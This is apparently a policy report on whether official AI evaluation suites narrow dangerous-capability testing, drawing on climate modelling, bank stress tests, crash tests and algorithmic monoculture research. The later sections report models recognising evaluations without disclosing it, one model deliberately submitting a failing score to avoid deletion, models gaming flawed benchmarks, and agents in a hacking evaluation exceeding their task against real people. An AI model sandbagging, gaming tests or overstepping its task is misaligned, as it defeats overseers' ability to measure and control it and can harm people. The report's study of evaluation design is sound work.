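*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 40 public benchmarks that test whether AI agents behave safely. Different groups developed them largely independently, with different measures and assumptions about threats, but the test environments were much less varied. Thirty-four used sandboxes, which imitate the systems an agent would work with, and only five used containers or live systems. If agents behave differently in an obviously artificial setting, most of these benchmarks would be wrong in the same way, even though they have no code or questions in common.

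Li and colleagues also ran 12 models on four of the benchmarks and compared the rankings using Kendall's W, which is 1 if all the rankings are identical and averages 0.25 for four random rankings. The result was 0.10, so there was no sign of agreement. This counts against the idea that benchmarks in general are near-copies. But it doesn't show that their errors are independent, because the four benchmarks covered three different risks, and a model can be good at avoiding one and bad at avoiding another.

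*Bench-2-CoP* (2025) used an AI model to sort 194,955 questions from widely used public benchmarks according to the capabilities and tendencies that matter under the EU's rules. The tendency to make things up had the most questions. The paper found none on escaping human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. These were mostly general benchmarks, so the result is weak evidence about the specialised tests in system cards. But it does show that a regulator could not cover the Code's main dangers by collecting popular benchmarks.

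### Which came first

Machine learning research was already concentrated on a small number of datasets before any of these government programmes began. In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021) found that work in most research areas became increasingly concentrated on fewer datasets between 2015 and 2020. By June 2021, datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all recorded uses across the field. Researchers had ordinary reasons to converge, since a familiar dataset saves work and makes results comparable.

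The history of the VCT fits this pattern. Anthropic was using it by July 2025, about seven months before SecureBio announced its European contract. SecureBio does not date the CAISI award, so it is less clear whether Anthropic's use came before that too. OpenAI and Anthropic both adopted ExploitBench within months of its publication, and neither cites a government recommendation as the reason.

Rapid progress in AI also pushes developers toward the same tests. OpenAI retired two older hacking tests because its models had become too good for the results to be informative, and Anthropic dropped one called CyberGym for the same reason. Developers whose models improve at a similar pace need harder tests at about the same time, and only a few groups can make them. SecureBio is one of those groups for biology, and its European contract will bring a test that three developers already use into an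 official framework.

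## Whether official endorsement narrows the methods in use

Anthropic was using the VCT months before the EU hired the test's maker, so endorsement did not cause all the overlap in AI testing, though it could still add to it. Nobody seems to have measured this effect for AI. The closest evidence comes from climate science, banking and car safety, where common programmes or influential tests have existed for longer.

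### Ways to narrow testing and ways to widen it

The most direct reason to expect narrowing is legal. Once a pass counts as proof of compliance, a second test does little to help the company with the regulator. If that test finds a danger, the company has to fix or delay the model, and it has a record that a court may later read. A company that cared only about its legal position would skip the second test even if it were free.

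Public money can also narrow testing. Few groups can build a good test of virology skills, and a large government contract may occupy one of them for years. The obvious way to check a new test is to compare it with the official one. If the new test finds a danger the official test missed, the finding will look like a false alarm, although that is when the new test would be most useful. Staff habits matter too, since an evaluator whose engineers all learned on Inspect will find it easier to write the next test in Inspect.

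Endorsement can also add tests. The EU tender pays for work that companies had little commercial reason to do, such as SecureBio's new tests for biological threats that existing tests miss. A legal duty to test creates customers for evaluators, and some evaluators will develop their own methods to stand out.

That second effect depends on whether governments let outsiders do the testing. *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* (Rosen and O'Brien) collects comments from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. One of its researchers, Theo Bearman, points out that the classified American benchmarking process has no apparent role for independent evaluators. He recommends rules that would give qualified outsiders access to models, partly because government testers may not keep up with the number of new models.

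### What common experiments did to climate research

The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP) lets climate modelling centres choose their own models, so it should narrow methods less than a canonical evaluation suite would. Touzé-Peiffer, Barberousse and Le Treut (2020) argue in *The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project* that it narrowed climate research anyway.

Much of CMIP's influence came through the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which summarises climate research for governments. Four of the seven figures in the policymakers' summary of its fourth assessment used CMIP results. To take part in each round of CMIP, centres needed an up-to-date global coupled model, the most comprehensive kind. Touzé-Peiffer and colleagues think this pressure drew effort away from simpler models, which leave out more of the climate system but make the remaining processes easier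 to understand. CMIP5 also took so much computing and staff time that it held up other research at the centres.

CMIP also changed how researchers studied the models. Before such projects, the people who analysed a model's results had usually helped to build it and knew its weaknesses. CMIP later gave everyone access to the data. Touzé-Peiffer and colleagues examined 280 papers from 2012 to 2018 that used CMIP5 results. Of the 98 that tried to explain the results, none looked in detail at how the models approximated the processes involved. A typical study of tropical rainfall compared rainfall with other outputs, such as sea temperature, and ignored the models' rainfall code. AI evaluators who download an official suite could similarly run every task without knowing which ones are unreliable.

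This is a historical argument with no comparison group. Other researchers had noted the preference for large models by 1998, only two years after CMIP began, and faster computers might have strengthened it anyway. Touzé-Peiffer and colleagues claim only that CMIP reinforced the trend. They also credit it with making research more efficient, since centres no longer had to design every experiment and data format themselves. But they doubt whether this more efficient research was the best way to understand the climate.

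Climate scientists have since loosened the programme by moving scenarios of future emissions out of the core experiments for CMIP6 and making them voluntary. One sub-project also compares simple models with complex ones. They could make these changes because they run CMIP themselves. AI evaluators would have less power to change a suite that a regulator had written into law.

### Bank stress tests and the fear of copying

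Banking is a closer comparison in one respect, because the regulator has its own models and the results have legal consequences. After the 2008 financial crisis, the US Federal Reserve began running regular stress tests on large banks. It uses its own models to estimate each bank's losses in a hypothetical severe recession, and uses the results to help set how much capital the bank must hold to absorb losses. According to the Federal Reserve (2025), the aim is to ensure that large banks can keep lending even in such a recession.

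A bank that must pass a stress test run on the Fed's model may see little reason to maintain a different one. Ben Bernanke, then the Fed's chair, warned of a "model monoculture" in 2013, according to *DFAST monoculture is its own test*, an article on Risk.net. Later reforms made a monoculture more likely by reducing most banks' obligation to produce stress-test figures with their own models.

Stress tests could make banks more alike in how they measure risk and in which loans and investments they hold. In the comparison with AI, the methods for measuring risk correspond to evaluations, and the holdings correspond to the models that developers build. Most of the evidence from banking is about holdings.

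### Why banks avoid sound but unfamiliar projects

*Stress tests and model monoculture* (Rhee and Dogra, 2024) shows how publishing test results can reduce variety even if every sound bank acts sensibly. An earlier draft, *Optimal Stress Tests and Diversification* (Dogra and Rhee, 2017), sets out the mathematics.

The economy in their model has two possible futures, G, with probability $p$, and D. Each ordinary bank chooses between two sound projects, one that pays only in G and one that pays only in D. Bad banks have projects that never pay. All the banks need to borrow from investors, who cannot tell them apart. The regulator can recognise the banks that chose the G project but cannot distinguish those that chose the D project from the bad banks.

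If the regulator publishes what it knows, investors can lend to G banks with confidence. The D banks have to borrow alongside the bad banks, usually at a higher interest rate. Banks foresee this when they choose their projects, so more of them choose G.

The draft's equations give the size of the shift in a simple case. Let $g$ be the share of ordinary banks that choose G, $x$ the amount each bank must borrow for every unit its project could pay, and $b$ the number of bad banks per ordinary bank. Assume that $b$ is fixed and low enough for every bank to get a loan. Banks stop switching when both projects are equally profitable:

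$$\frac{p}{g} - x = \frac{1-p}{1-g} - x\,\frac{1-g+b}{1-g}$$

On each side, the first term is the value of the project and the second is the cost of borrowing. (The values depend on $g$ because investors dislike risk and pay more for a project that few other banks have chosen.) The D banks' borrowing cost is higher because investors must recover what they lose on the bad banks. Solving for $g$ gives:

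$$g = \frac{p}{1-xb}$$

Without publication, $g$ would equal $p$, which is also the best mix for investors. With invented values of $p = 0.6$, $x = 0.5$ and $b = 0.4$, publication raises the share of G banks from 60% to 75%. If future D occurs, 25 projects succeed per 100 ordinary banks instead of 40.

Once banks have chosen their projects, publishing the results never makes society worse off in this model. But a regulator that can commit to a policy beforehand should publish only when bad banks are very common, because investors then need the warning, or very rare. When they are very rare, a bank the regulator doesn't recognise is probably a sound D bank, and investors will lend to it cheaply because such banks are scarce. The example above falls between these cases, so the regulator should not publish.

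For AI, the G banks correspond to evaluators with familiar tests, the D banks to evaluators with sound but unusual tests, and the bad banks to careless evaluators. A regulator that published a list of accepted tests would treat evaluators with sound but unusual tests the same as careless ones. By this reasoning, such a list is easiest to justify when careless testing is very common.

The comparison may understate the loss of variety in AI testing, because investors in the model pay more for scarce projects, while AI developers have no similar reason to pay more for an unusual test. But the result depends on the regulator being unable to recognise good but unfamiliar work, and a regulator with enough expert staff would make that mistake less often.

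### Why a secret test may preserve a bank's own judgement

*Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, by Leitner and Williams (2023), addresses the different question of whether regulators should show banks the model before the test. In their 2020 draft, a bank can buy a risky asset. The bank knows exactly what the asset would be worth in a crisis, but the regulator has only a rough estimate. The bank always wants the asset, but society benefits only if the asset would be worth enough in a crisis. If the bank buys it and the regulator's estimate is below the pass mark, the bank fails the test, has to replace the asset with a safe one and bears a cost.

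If the regulator reveals its estimate, the bank buys whenever the estimate is good enough to pass, even when it knows the asset is dangerous. If the estimate is secret, the bank has to consider the risk of failing. Let $q$ be the chance of passing, $u$ the bank's gain from the asset and $c$ the cost of failing. The bank buys only if $qu$ exceeds $(1-q)c$, or equivalently if:

$$q > \frac{c}{u+c}$$

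If failing would cost the bank three times what it would gain by passing, it needs more than a 75% chance of passing to expect a gain. Better assets are more likely to pass, so the bank now has to use its own knowledge of the asset to decide, whereas disclosure makes that knowledge irrelevant.

The disadvantage of secrecy is that a nervous bank will avoid some assets that would be good for society. The regulator can reduce this problem by lowering the pass mark. Leitner and Williams find that if the regulator can set the mark freely, complete secrecy is better than complete disclosure. Partial disclosure can be better still, for example if banks have a strong appetite for risk. If banks differ greatly and must all meet the same mark, full disclosure may be better than secrecy, because no single mark suits both cautious and reckless banks.

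The classified NSA benchmark resembles the secret test, but a developer whose model crosses its threshold faces only closer attention. The benchmark therefore gives the developer little reason to investigate its model's hacking ability. A secret test that could block a release would give a much stronger reason, but it might also lead the developer to hold back some safe models.

Even published examples can lead the institutions being tested to make similar choices. The Fed has published illustrations of how its stress-test models treat hypothetical loan portfolios. Leitner and Williams warn in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2020), a summary for Duke University, that too many banks may invest in those portfolios because they know how the Fed will judge them. Sample questions from an official AI test could similarly lead developers to concentrate on the dangers in the samples.

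### What happened to the tested banks

In *The Impact of Regulatory Stress Tests on Banks' Portfolio Similarity*, Bräuning and Fillat (2025) found that the portfolios of the largest American banks have grown more similar since 2012. Using data on individual loans, they attribute this to stress testing. Banks cut back on the kinds of loans that lose most under the tests and moved towards similarly diversified portfolios. The banking system as a whole became more concentrated, even though each bank could look well diversified by itself.

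*United They Fall* (Gandhi and Purnanandam, 2023) compares banks that took the tests with untested banks, other financial firms and companies outside finance. The tested banks became more similar in their exposure to risk, but the other groups did not, so a general change in the economy is an unlikely explanation. The comparison doesn't fully separate the effect of the tests from that of other rules that applied mainly to large banks after the crisis.

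Until 2019 the Fed described its models only broadly, so secrecy did not prevent the early part of this convergence. Banks could presumably learn from each year's results which loans the Fed treated harshly. An AI developer that repeatedly submitted models to a secret benchmark could likewise learn about the benchmark from the scores.

These studies are good evidence that official tests can change what they measure, but they don't establish that banks' methods of assessing risk converged. Gutierrez Gallardo's *Stress testing convergence* comes closer. It describes stress-test results converging and banks starting to manage their capital according to the Fed's projections, giving the Fed's models increasing influence over the whole financial system. But results can also converge because everyone's estimates have improved, so a comparison of the banks' models would be stronger evidence of copying.

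### The Fed's decision to open its models

The Fed has now chosen to disclose more about its stress tests. In December 2024 it announced changes to the tests, and industry groups sued the same month to demand more transparency and a say in the rules. In October 2025 it asked for public comment on a package of proposals. The Fed staff's *Proposals to enhance the transparency and public accountability of the Board's stress testing framework* (2025) describes how the Fed would publish its models for comment, along with changes to how it designs the tests' hypothetical recessions.

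Michael Barr, a Fed governor, objected in a statement that the Federal Reserve (2025) published that month. He expected banks to invest less in their own risk management and to focus on the Fed's models and the limited range of conditions in its scenarios, which he said could lead to a "model monoculture." He also thought the new limits on the scenarios would make the tests easier to game and less able to find unusual risks.

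Barr (2026) also argues, in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test Scenarios*, that putting stress test models through public comment makes the tests stagnate. His example is a plan to leave banks' capital buffers at old levels instead of updating them with the 2026 results. Such delays would be a bigger problem for AI regulators, because developers already retire hacking tests that have become too easy, sometimes within a single generation of models.

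The Fed's board approved the final rules by 6 votes to 1 on 30 September 2026, according to *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (Campbell, 2026). The rules stay close to the proposal. The Fed will invite comment every year on its scenarios and on major changes to its models, according to *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革* (Bao), a Chinese news report on the vote. It will also average each bank's two latest results when it sets capital requirements, starting in 2028 so that the average covers only results from models that have been through public comment. The Fed expects the changes to halve the yearly swings in capital requirements without materially altering the overall level.

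Banking groups welcomed the rules and said public participation would make the tests more accurate. Their argument is serious because outsiders can find errors only in models they can see. Barr, who cast the only vote against the rules, expects the changes to weaken the tests considerably and leave banks less resilient.

The final rules are too recent to show who is right about monoculture, but researchers could check whether the loss estimates from banks' in-house models move towards the Fed's after disclosure. This will work only if banks still produce such estimates. The Systemic Risk Centre (2026) recommends that banks and supervisors each build their own models and run their tests at the same time, which would keep this check possible and make copying easier to notice.

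### Cars built for one side of the test

In 2012, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, introduced a crash test in which only the front corner on the driver's side hits a barrier. Carmakers redesigned many models to do well on it. In 2016, IIHS ran the equivalent test on the passenger side of seven small SUVs that all had its top rating for the driver's side. Only one would have earned the top rating on the passenger side too. IIHS began rating passenger-side protection in 2017.

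Some automakers had evidently improved the driver's side, which IIHS tested, more than the passenger side. Passengers were not necessarily worse off than before 2012, because the driver's side may just have improved faster. IIHS ratings have no legal force, so a test can strongly influence design just because buyers pay attention to it.

As with the banks, carmakers changed the product to fit the test, and the case is weak evidence on whether they abandoned their own safety tests. It does illustrate the value of changing one detail, since IIHS exposed the weakness by running almost the same test on the other side of the car.

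### When companies help write the tests

AI companies help create the tests that governments may use to judge them. For example, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all contributed to ExploitGym. In *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, Abdu and Jacobs (2026) argue that companies and governments present such evaluations as if they were technical standards, which gives the evaluations more authority than is justified.

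Experts and affected groups normally try to agree on a technical standard before evaluators check products against it. Abdu and Jacobs argue that in AI, the evaluations have come first and replaced that agreement. Companies often release evaluations without consulting outsiders, and by doing so present themselves as experts on questions such as child safety or elections.

Their account also contains an argument for official suites. New AI benchmarks appear constantly, and there is little consensus about which ones suit which purpose, so a company can choose the tests that make it look good. A government that named a test would take away that choice, and some narrowing would be an improvement if the test were sound.

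The danger is that the government would choose a test the companies had written, which would give official authority to their ideas about which risks matter and leave out any risks they had overlooked. Abdu and Jacobs note that powerful firms have previously promoted complex standards that burden competitors, or influenced the research and committees behind a standard. They recommend agreeing on standards before evaluations begin and representing the public in the process, but they don't think making evaluations more like standards would solve the problem by itself.

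The essay draws on policy documents, company statements and the history of standards. It explains how company influence could spread through official tests but does not measure which tests evaluators adopt or drop after a government endorses one.

### A study that could settle the question

No before-and-after study of an official AI evaluation suite appears to exist. The American framework and the EU's enforcement powers are only four months old, so any study would still be at an early stage.

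A good study would start with a list of every dangerous-capability test that each developer ran before endorsement, including unpublished ones. For each test, researchers would record where the questions, software, grader and elicitation method came from. They would repeat this every year and note why developers had dropped or added tests.

They would also need a comparison group, because developers may converge anyway as their models outgrow the same old tests. One option is to compare a field where the government has endorsed a test with a field where it has not:

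$$\text{effect} = (\text{change in endorsed field}) - (\text{change in comparison field})$$

In the system cards and related documents from 2026, two or more developers used 4 of the 11 named hacking tests (36%) and 4 of the 20 biology tests (20%). Suppose that a year later these shares were 60% and 30%. The share would have risen by 24 percentage points for hacking tests and 10 for biology tests, so the estimated effect of the American hacking benchmark would be the difference, 14 points.

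Biology is an imperfect comparison, however, because the EU is paying for biology tests. The AI Office could enable a better study by releasing its finished tools for one danger at a time, in random order. If developers dropped their own tests soon after each release, and only for that danger, endorsement would be the likely cause. Five groups of tools are too few for precise statistics, but a consistent pattern would be informative. Researchers could also compare developers that follow the EU Code with developers that do not.

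Endorsement could bring in new evaluators and also make all their tests more alike, so counting tests would not be enough. Five tests with an error correlation of 0.3 provide about as much evidence as 2.3 independent tests, while ten tests with a correlation of 0.5 provide only as much as 1.8. The number of tests could therefore double while the evidence became weaker. To detect this, researchers would have to run the old and new tests on AI models whose abilities they had already confirmed by other means, and check whether the new tests were more likely to fail on the same cases.

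## What a common suite costs and what it gains

Endorsement could narrow testing and still do good if the tests evaluators drop are worse than the official suite. But a well-known suite loses some of its value, because developers can prepare for it and models may recognise it. Governments can limit these losses, though most remedies have drawbacks.

### Training towards a known test

Public test questions can enter a model's training data by accident, because developers train models on huge amounts of text from the web. A developer can also write similar questions and train on them deliberately. In both cases, the score stops measuring the wider ability that the questions sample.

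This makes a model look better than it is on most benchmarks, but more dangerous than it is on a dangerous-capability test. The second error is serious, but it doesn't give false reassurance. A developer that wants its model to pass a dangerous-capability test has the opposite incentive, to make the model fail those particular questions.

Suppose a model has 1,000 dangerous skills and a public test covers 100 of them. If the developer removes only those 100, the model's score drops from 100% to zero, although it still has the other 900. If an evaluator then wrote ten secret questions about skills chosen at random from the original 1,000, the model would answer nine on average. The chance that it would answer none is less than one in ten billion.

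Secret or changing questions are therefore a good remedy, and even a small set helps. Changing the questions makes this year's score no longer comparable with last year's, but an evaluator can link the two by reusing some old questions in each new version, provided those questions stay secret. New questions don't fix flaws in the parts of a test that stay the same, such as a faulty grader.

Tests of agents are harder to refresh. *Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science* (Xuan, Song and colleagues, 2026) warns that overfitting, gaming and leaks return in a new form when evaluators judge a sequence of actions instead of a single answer. If an evaluator renames the machines in a hacking exercise but keeps the network's layout, a model that has learned the layout still has an advantage.

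A model can also exploit a test without any special preparation by its developer. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, describes giving Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a public benchmark's programming task that was known to be flawed. The model did an unusual amount of work outside the part of the program the benchmark measured and tuned its solution to the evaluation data. A flaw like that in an official suite would inflate the scores every evaluator got from it.

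### Models that recognise the test

A pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it. Constantin's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (2026) reports that Neo Research found the Chinese models Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can also tell when they are in an evaluation.

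The 96% figure refers to Mythos 5.2 considering that it might be in a test, which is weaker than concluding that it was in one. The figure also comes from an alignment evaluation, which measures whether a model is inclined to misbehave, so it does not show that Mythos 5.2 held back in a test of dangerous abilities. But a model can hold back. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* describes one that worked out every correct answer and then deliberately submitted a failing score to avoid deletion, although nobody had told it to preserve itself.

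Evaluators also cannot reliably measure whether a model recognises tests by reading what it writes, because it may recognise a test without mentioning it. According to IAPS, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. AISI found that recent models are better than older ones at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, though they struggle to do this over tens of thousands of words.

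Nobody seems to have tested whether models can more easily recognize a test when it comes from a familiar suite. They plausibly can, since their training data may include descriptions of the suite's tasks. But when a model already suspects a test in 96% of cases, familiarity cannot raise that rate much. It could still make the model more certain, or help it identify what the test measures.

Knowing what a test measures may affect a model's performance more than knowing it is being tested. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety evaluations and in comparable real use. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it the evaluation's correct objective, or an incorrect one, shifted its performance substantially,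 in opposite directions. A model that knew an official suite well might know the objective without being told.

All six models did worse in the evaluations than in real use, so the gap did not create false reassurance. It was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong objective. Results could differ in tests of dangerous abilities, where a model would have to do worse on purpose to appear harmless.

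A smaller experiment had a different result. peralice added a line to one task telling the model that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while the older Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The line reveals part of the objective, which may explain why it had more effect than simply saying that the agent was in an evaluation. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

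A more direct experiment would be to build two equally difficult versions of a test, publish one, keep the other secret, and run both on models trained before and after publication. If only the newer models recognised the published version more often than the secret one, familiarity would be the likely cause. The experiment should also compare scores, because recognition does no harm if the model performs just as well.

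Using several different tests will not solve the problem if models recognise all of them. *where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Apollo Research saw so much evaluation awareness in early versions of Opus 4.6 that it did not expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. Another evaluator with a new test would probably have had the same problem. Recognition is therefore a reason to avoid a common suite only to the extent that familiarity with the suite makes models more likely to recognise it.

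### Dangers that nobody listed

In August 2026, AISI reported that AI agents in one of its hacking evaluations had gone beyond their assigned task and taken sustained action against real people. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) explains that the agents had internet access because a real attacker would have it. A score for hacking skill alone would not have revealed these actions.

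To catch such surprises, the EU Code of Practice requires open-ended testing alongside other evaluations. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes a similar approach, which combines fixed tests for known risks with monitoring during training and internal use, simulations of deployment, and audits in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. These methods look for misaligned behaviour, but using fixed tests for known risks and open-ended methods for surprises also makes sense for dangerous abilities.

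A duty to do open-ended testing is hard to enforce. A company could spend one afternoon on it and truthfully report that it found nothing. A regulator can ask who did the testing, how long they spent, what access they had and what they tried, but it can't easily set a pass mark. When money is short, a company is likely to cut open-ended testing first, because doing less of it won't lower the company's score on the official suite.

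Relying on a common suite can also mean relying on one tester. After the August incident, AISI paused its highest-risk hacking evaluations and could not resume most activity until around the end of September. A regulator that depended on AISI for those results would have had to wait or allow models to be released without them. Evaluators with their own exercises and security could have continued testing.

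### Secret tests and hidden errors

Secret questions are harder to train on, but fewer people can find mistakes in them.

Suppose each outside user of a test has a 20% chance of noticing a particular fault, independently of the others. With 20 users, the chance that at least one notices is $1 - 0.8^{20}$, or about 99%. With five, it is 67%. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that a government could keep a test secret from developers and still find many of its faults by showing it to a few outside reviewers.

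Governments could follow the example of a recent arrangement between OpenAI and Transluce, a research group that studies how AI systems behave. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (November 2026) describes a six-week project in which Transluce staff will work at OpenAI, review the scope and quality of the company's internal alignment evaluations, and report their findings to OpenAI and the public. Reviewers with security clearance could examine the NSA's classified benchmark in the same way and publish an assessment that does not reveal the questions.

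Such reviewers should read a secret test, run it on several models and read the failed attempts. A reviewer who saw only Inspect's instructions could easily have missed the problem with the dollar sign. A six-week visit may be long enough for one such review, but the test and the models will both change afterwards.

### What evaluators gain by sharing a suite

The most obvious gain is comparable results. If two developers use different tests and get different scores, a regulator can't tell whether the models differ or only the tests do.

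Assumptions about the attacker are an important source of such differences. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, Zhang (2026) argues that evaluations often leave these assumptions unstated or specify them inconsistently, and that results cannot be properly compared until evaluators make the assumptions explicit. One biology test might assume a trained microbiologist with a laboratory and a year to work, while another assumes a novice with a few weeks. A model could fail to help the novice and still be very useful to the microbiologist.

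Zhang proposes describing attackers by six attributes:

- technical sophistication
- prior knowledge of the field
- organisational capacity
- operational infrastructure
- financial capacity
- time available

Each attribute has several levels, drawn from research on terrorism, biosecurity and cybersecurity. Evaluators would choose the levels before testing, much as medical researchers publish their analysis plan before seeing a trial's results. Zhang considers this particularly urgent for models whose weights anyone can download, because a developer that has underestimated the attackers can't take the weights back.

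This is a good argument for a common vocabulary but a weaker one for common tasks, because two evaluators could assume the same attacker and still write different tests. Zhang's project develops the scheme from existing literature, so it is not yet known whether evaluators who use it get more comparable results.

A common suite also gives organisations with weak testing a minimum standard to meet. The Center for Global Development reports that experts discussing AI products for development work at one of its meetings supported defining "minimum viable evaluations", because many development organisations and governments lack the resources for the most advanced methods. The same reasoning applies at least as strongly to testing for biological weapons risks, where a small developer may not know any virologists. Even a flawed official suite is an improvement for a developer that would otherwise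 do no dangerous-capability testing.

Sharing also saves money. Ten developers that each commission a virology test pay for ten sets of questions and compete for the same few experts. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, on the OECD's AI policy site, adds that standardised evaluations would make it cheaper for companies to operate in several countries and easier for new ones to enter the market. The roadmap does not estimate the savings. It also recommends balancing standardisation with customisation for different languages, cultures and uses.

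Finally, an official suite makes it harder to shop for a lenient evaluator. Suppose three evaluators each miss a dangerous ability 30% of the time, independently. A developer that hires all three and publishes only the most favourable result has about a 66% chance ($1 - 0.7^3$) of publishing one that misses the ability. With a single compulsory test of the same quality, the chance is 30%. But a regulator could also prevent this by making developers publish every result, which would keep the variety of tests.

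### The debate about algorithmic monoculture

Researchers have debated a similar problem in hiring and lending, where many firms may use the same algorithm to judge applicants. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed that a group of employers can make worse decisions overall by adopting the same algorithm, even if it is more accurate than the method each would otherwise use. If two employers share a ranking and the first hires the top candidate, the second has to take the runner-up. With its own ranking, the second employer might notice a good candidate whom the first underrated.

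Raghavan has since examined the case against monoculture more sceptically. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) consider three objections to monoculture, about exclusion, agency and information.

The objection about exclusion is that an applicant whom the shared algorithm ranks low will be rejected everywhere. Hedden and Raghavan reply that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people will go without one, however many algorithms there are. In their example, two firms hire in turn from three candidates. A given candidate ends up without a job in two of the six possible rankings if the firms share a ranking, and in 12 of the 36 possible pairs if they rank separately, so the chance is one in three either way.

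That reply does not apply to AI testing. Hedden and Raghavan accept that an applicant has a better chance with several algorithms if every firm hires anyone who scores above a fixed mark. They set this case aside because it implies that a variety of algorithms creates jobs. But dangerous-capability tests use fixed marks, and any number of models can exceed them. One test may catch a model that another misses, so this objection is serious in AI testing, even though it is the weakest one in hiring.

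On agency, they find arguments on both sides. A single algorithm can make it harder for people to work towards a better outcome, but it can also make the system easier to game. Gaming is the relevant concern when developers train towards a known test.

They find the objection about information the most convincing. Employers who share an algorithm lose the "wisdom of crowds", the tendency of varied judgements to correct one another's errors. The algorithm also favours familiar types of candidate, so employers learn less about people unlike those they have already hired. An official AI suite could similarly keep producing information about known dangers and very little about new ones.

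This objection applies only when the shared algorithm is about as good as each of the algorithms it replaces; a better one might still be worth having. A single system could also combine all the separate algorithms and do at least as well as they did, though Hedden and Raghavan are unsure whether this is practical in hiring. It may be easier in AI testing, where a government can put tests by several teams into one suite and treat a positive result on any of them as a warning, without merging the scores. The teams would still need to avoid sharing software, graders and elicitation methods.

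Hedden and Raghavan also point out that under a monoculture, discrimination may be easier to find and correct because every decision comes from one algorithm. The same is true of faults in an official test, since a single correction fixes the test for everyone.

### One good test against three weaker ones

Suppose an official test that misses a dangerous ability 10% of the time would replace three tests that each miss it 30% of the time. If any positive result counts as a warning, the three tests together miss the ability only when all of them miss it. If their misses are independent, this happens $0.3^3$, or 2.7%, of the time, so the three weaker tests together miss the ability less often than the official one.

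As in the earlier example with five tests, a shared defect changes the answer. Let $d$ be the probability that the defect blinds all three tests. To keep each test's overall miss rate at 30%, its miss rate when the defect is not at work must be $(0.3-d)/(1-d)$. The probability that all three miss is then:

$$d + (1-d)\left(\frac{0.3-d}{1-d}\right)^3$$

| Share of the 30% miss rate due to the defect | Probability that all three tests miss |
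|---|---|
| None | 2.7% |
| 5 points | 6.7% |
| 8.9 points | 10% |
| 15 points | 15.5% |
| All 30 points | 30% |

The three weaker tests catch more of the dangerous models than the official test does only if the defect accounts for less than 8.9 points. The official test is clearly better if the defect accounts for half of the weaker tests' misses. To estimate how much the defect accounts for, evaluators must run the tests on models whose abilities they have already confirmed.

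More tests also raise more false alarms. If each test wrongly flags 5% of harmless models, independently of the others, three tests will flag $1-0.95^3$, or 14.3%. Let $p$ be the share of models that are dangerous, $M$ the cost of missing one and $F$ the cost of a false alarm. Three independent tests are then better than the official test if:

$$p(0.10-0.027)M > (1-p)(0.143-0.05)F$$

If one model in ten is dangerous, a miss has to be at least 11 times as harmful as a false alarm. That seems likely when a miss could contribute to a pandemic and a false alarm delays a release by a few weeks. It is less clear for milder dangers. Evaluators can also reduce the harm from false alarms by reading the record of any run that raises one, but after a miss they have no reason to look again.

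A government can combine the two options. If evaluators keep one of the weaker tests alongside the official one, and the two share no defect, the probability that both miss a dangerous ability is $0.1 \times 0.3$, or 3%. That is almost as good as three independent weak tests, with fewer false alarms (just under 10%). In this example, the official test does harm only if it replaces all the others. The miss and false-alarm rates here are invented, but the advantage of adding a different test, even a mediocre one, does not depend much on the exact values.

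### Common reporting with different tasks

Governments could get many of the gains of a common suite by standardising how evaluators describe and report their tests, while leaving them free to use different tasks.

Xuan and colleagues offer a way to do this for tests of agents. They describe an evaluation as a procedure that turns evidence into a judgement. The evidence might be a final answer or a full record of the agent's actions, including its tool use and exchanges with people or other agents. The judgement might be about whether the agent succeeded, how efficiently it worked, whether it recovered from mistakes or whether it behaved safely. Stating the evidence and the judgement lets readers compare tests that cover different kinds of task.

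In "The Last Ones", evaluators examine a model's activity on the network and judge it mainly by how many steps it completed, regardless of stealth. Another evaluator could build a different network, report the same details and add a score for stealth. Readers would then know why a model did well on one exercise and badly on the other.

A common format can also expose gaps that many tests share. Xuan and colleagues mapped a representative set of interactive benchmarks into such a format and found that most mainly measured whether the agent completed its task. Few measured whether it could recover from errors or cope with changing conditions. Many recorded the agent's whole sequence of actions but scored only the outcome.

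The table shows one way to divide a test into common and varied parts, using Zhang's attributes for the attacker.

| Part of the test | Every evaluator reports | Each evaluator chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Skill, knowledge, organisation, equipment, money and time | Which attackers to add to a minimum list |
| Tasks | Which ability they sample and where they came from | The tasks |
| Elicitation | Prompts, tools, token limit and number of attempts | The method, above a minimum effort |
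| Grading | How a run becomes a score and how refusals count | The grader |
| Results | Every attempt, including unfavourable ones | Any further analysis |

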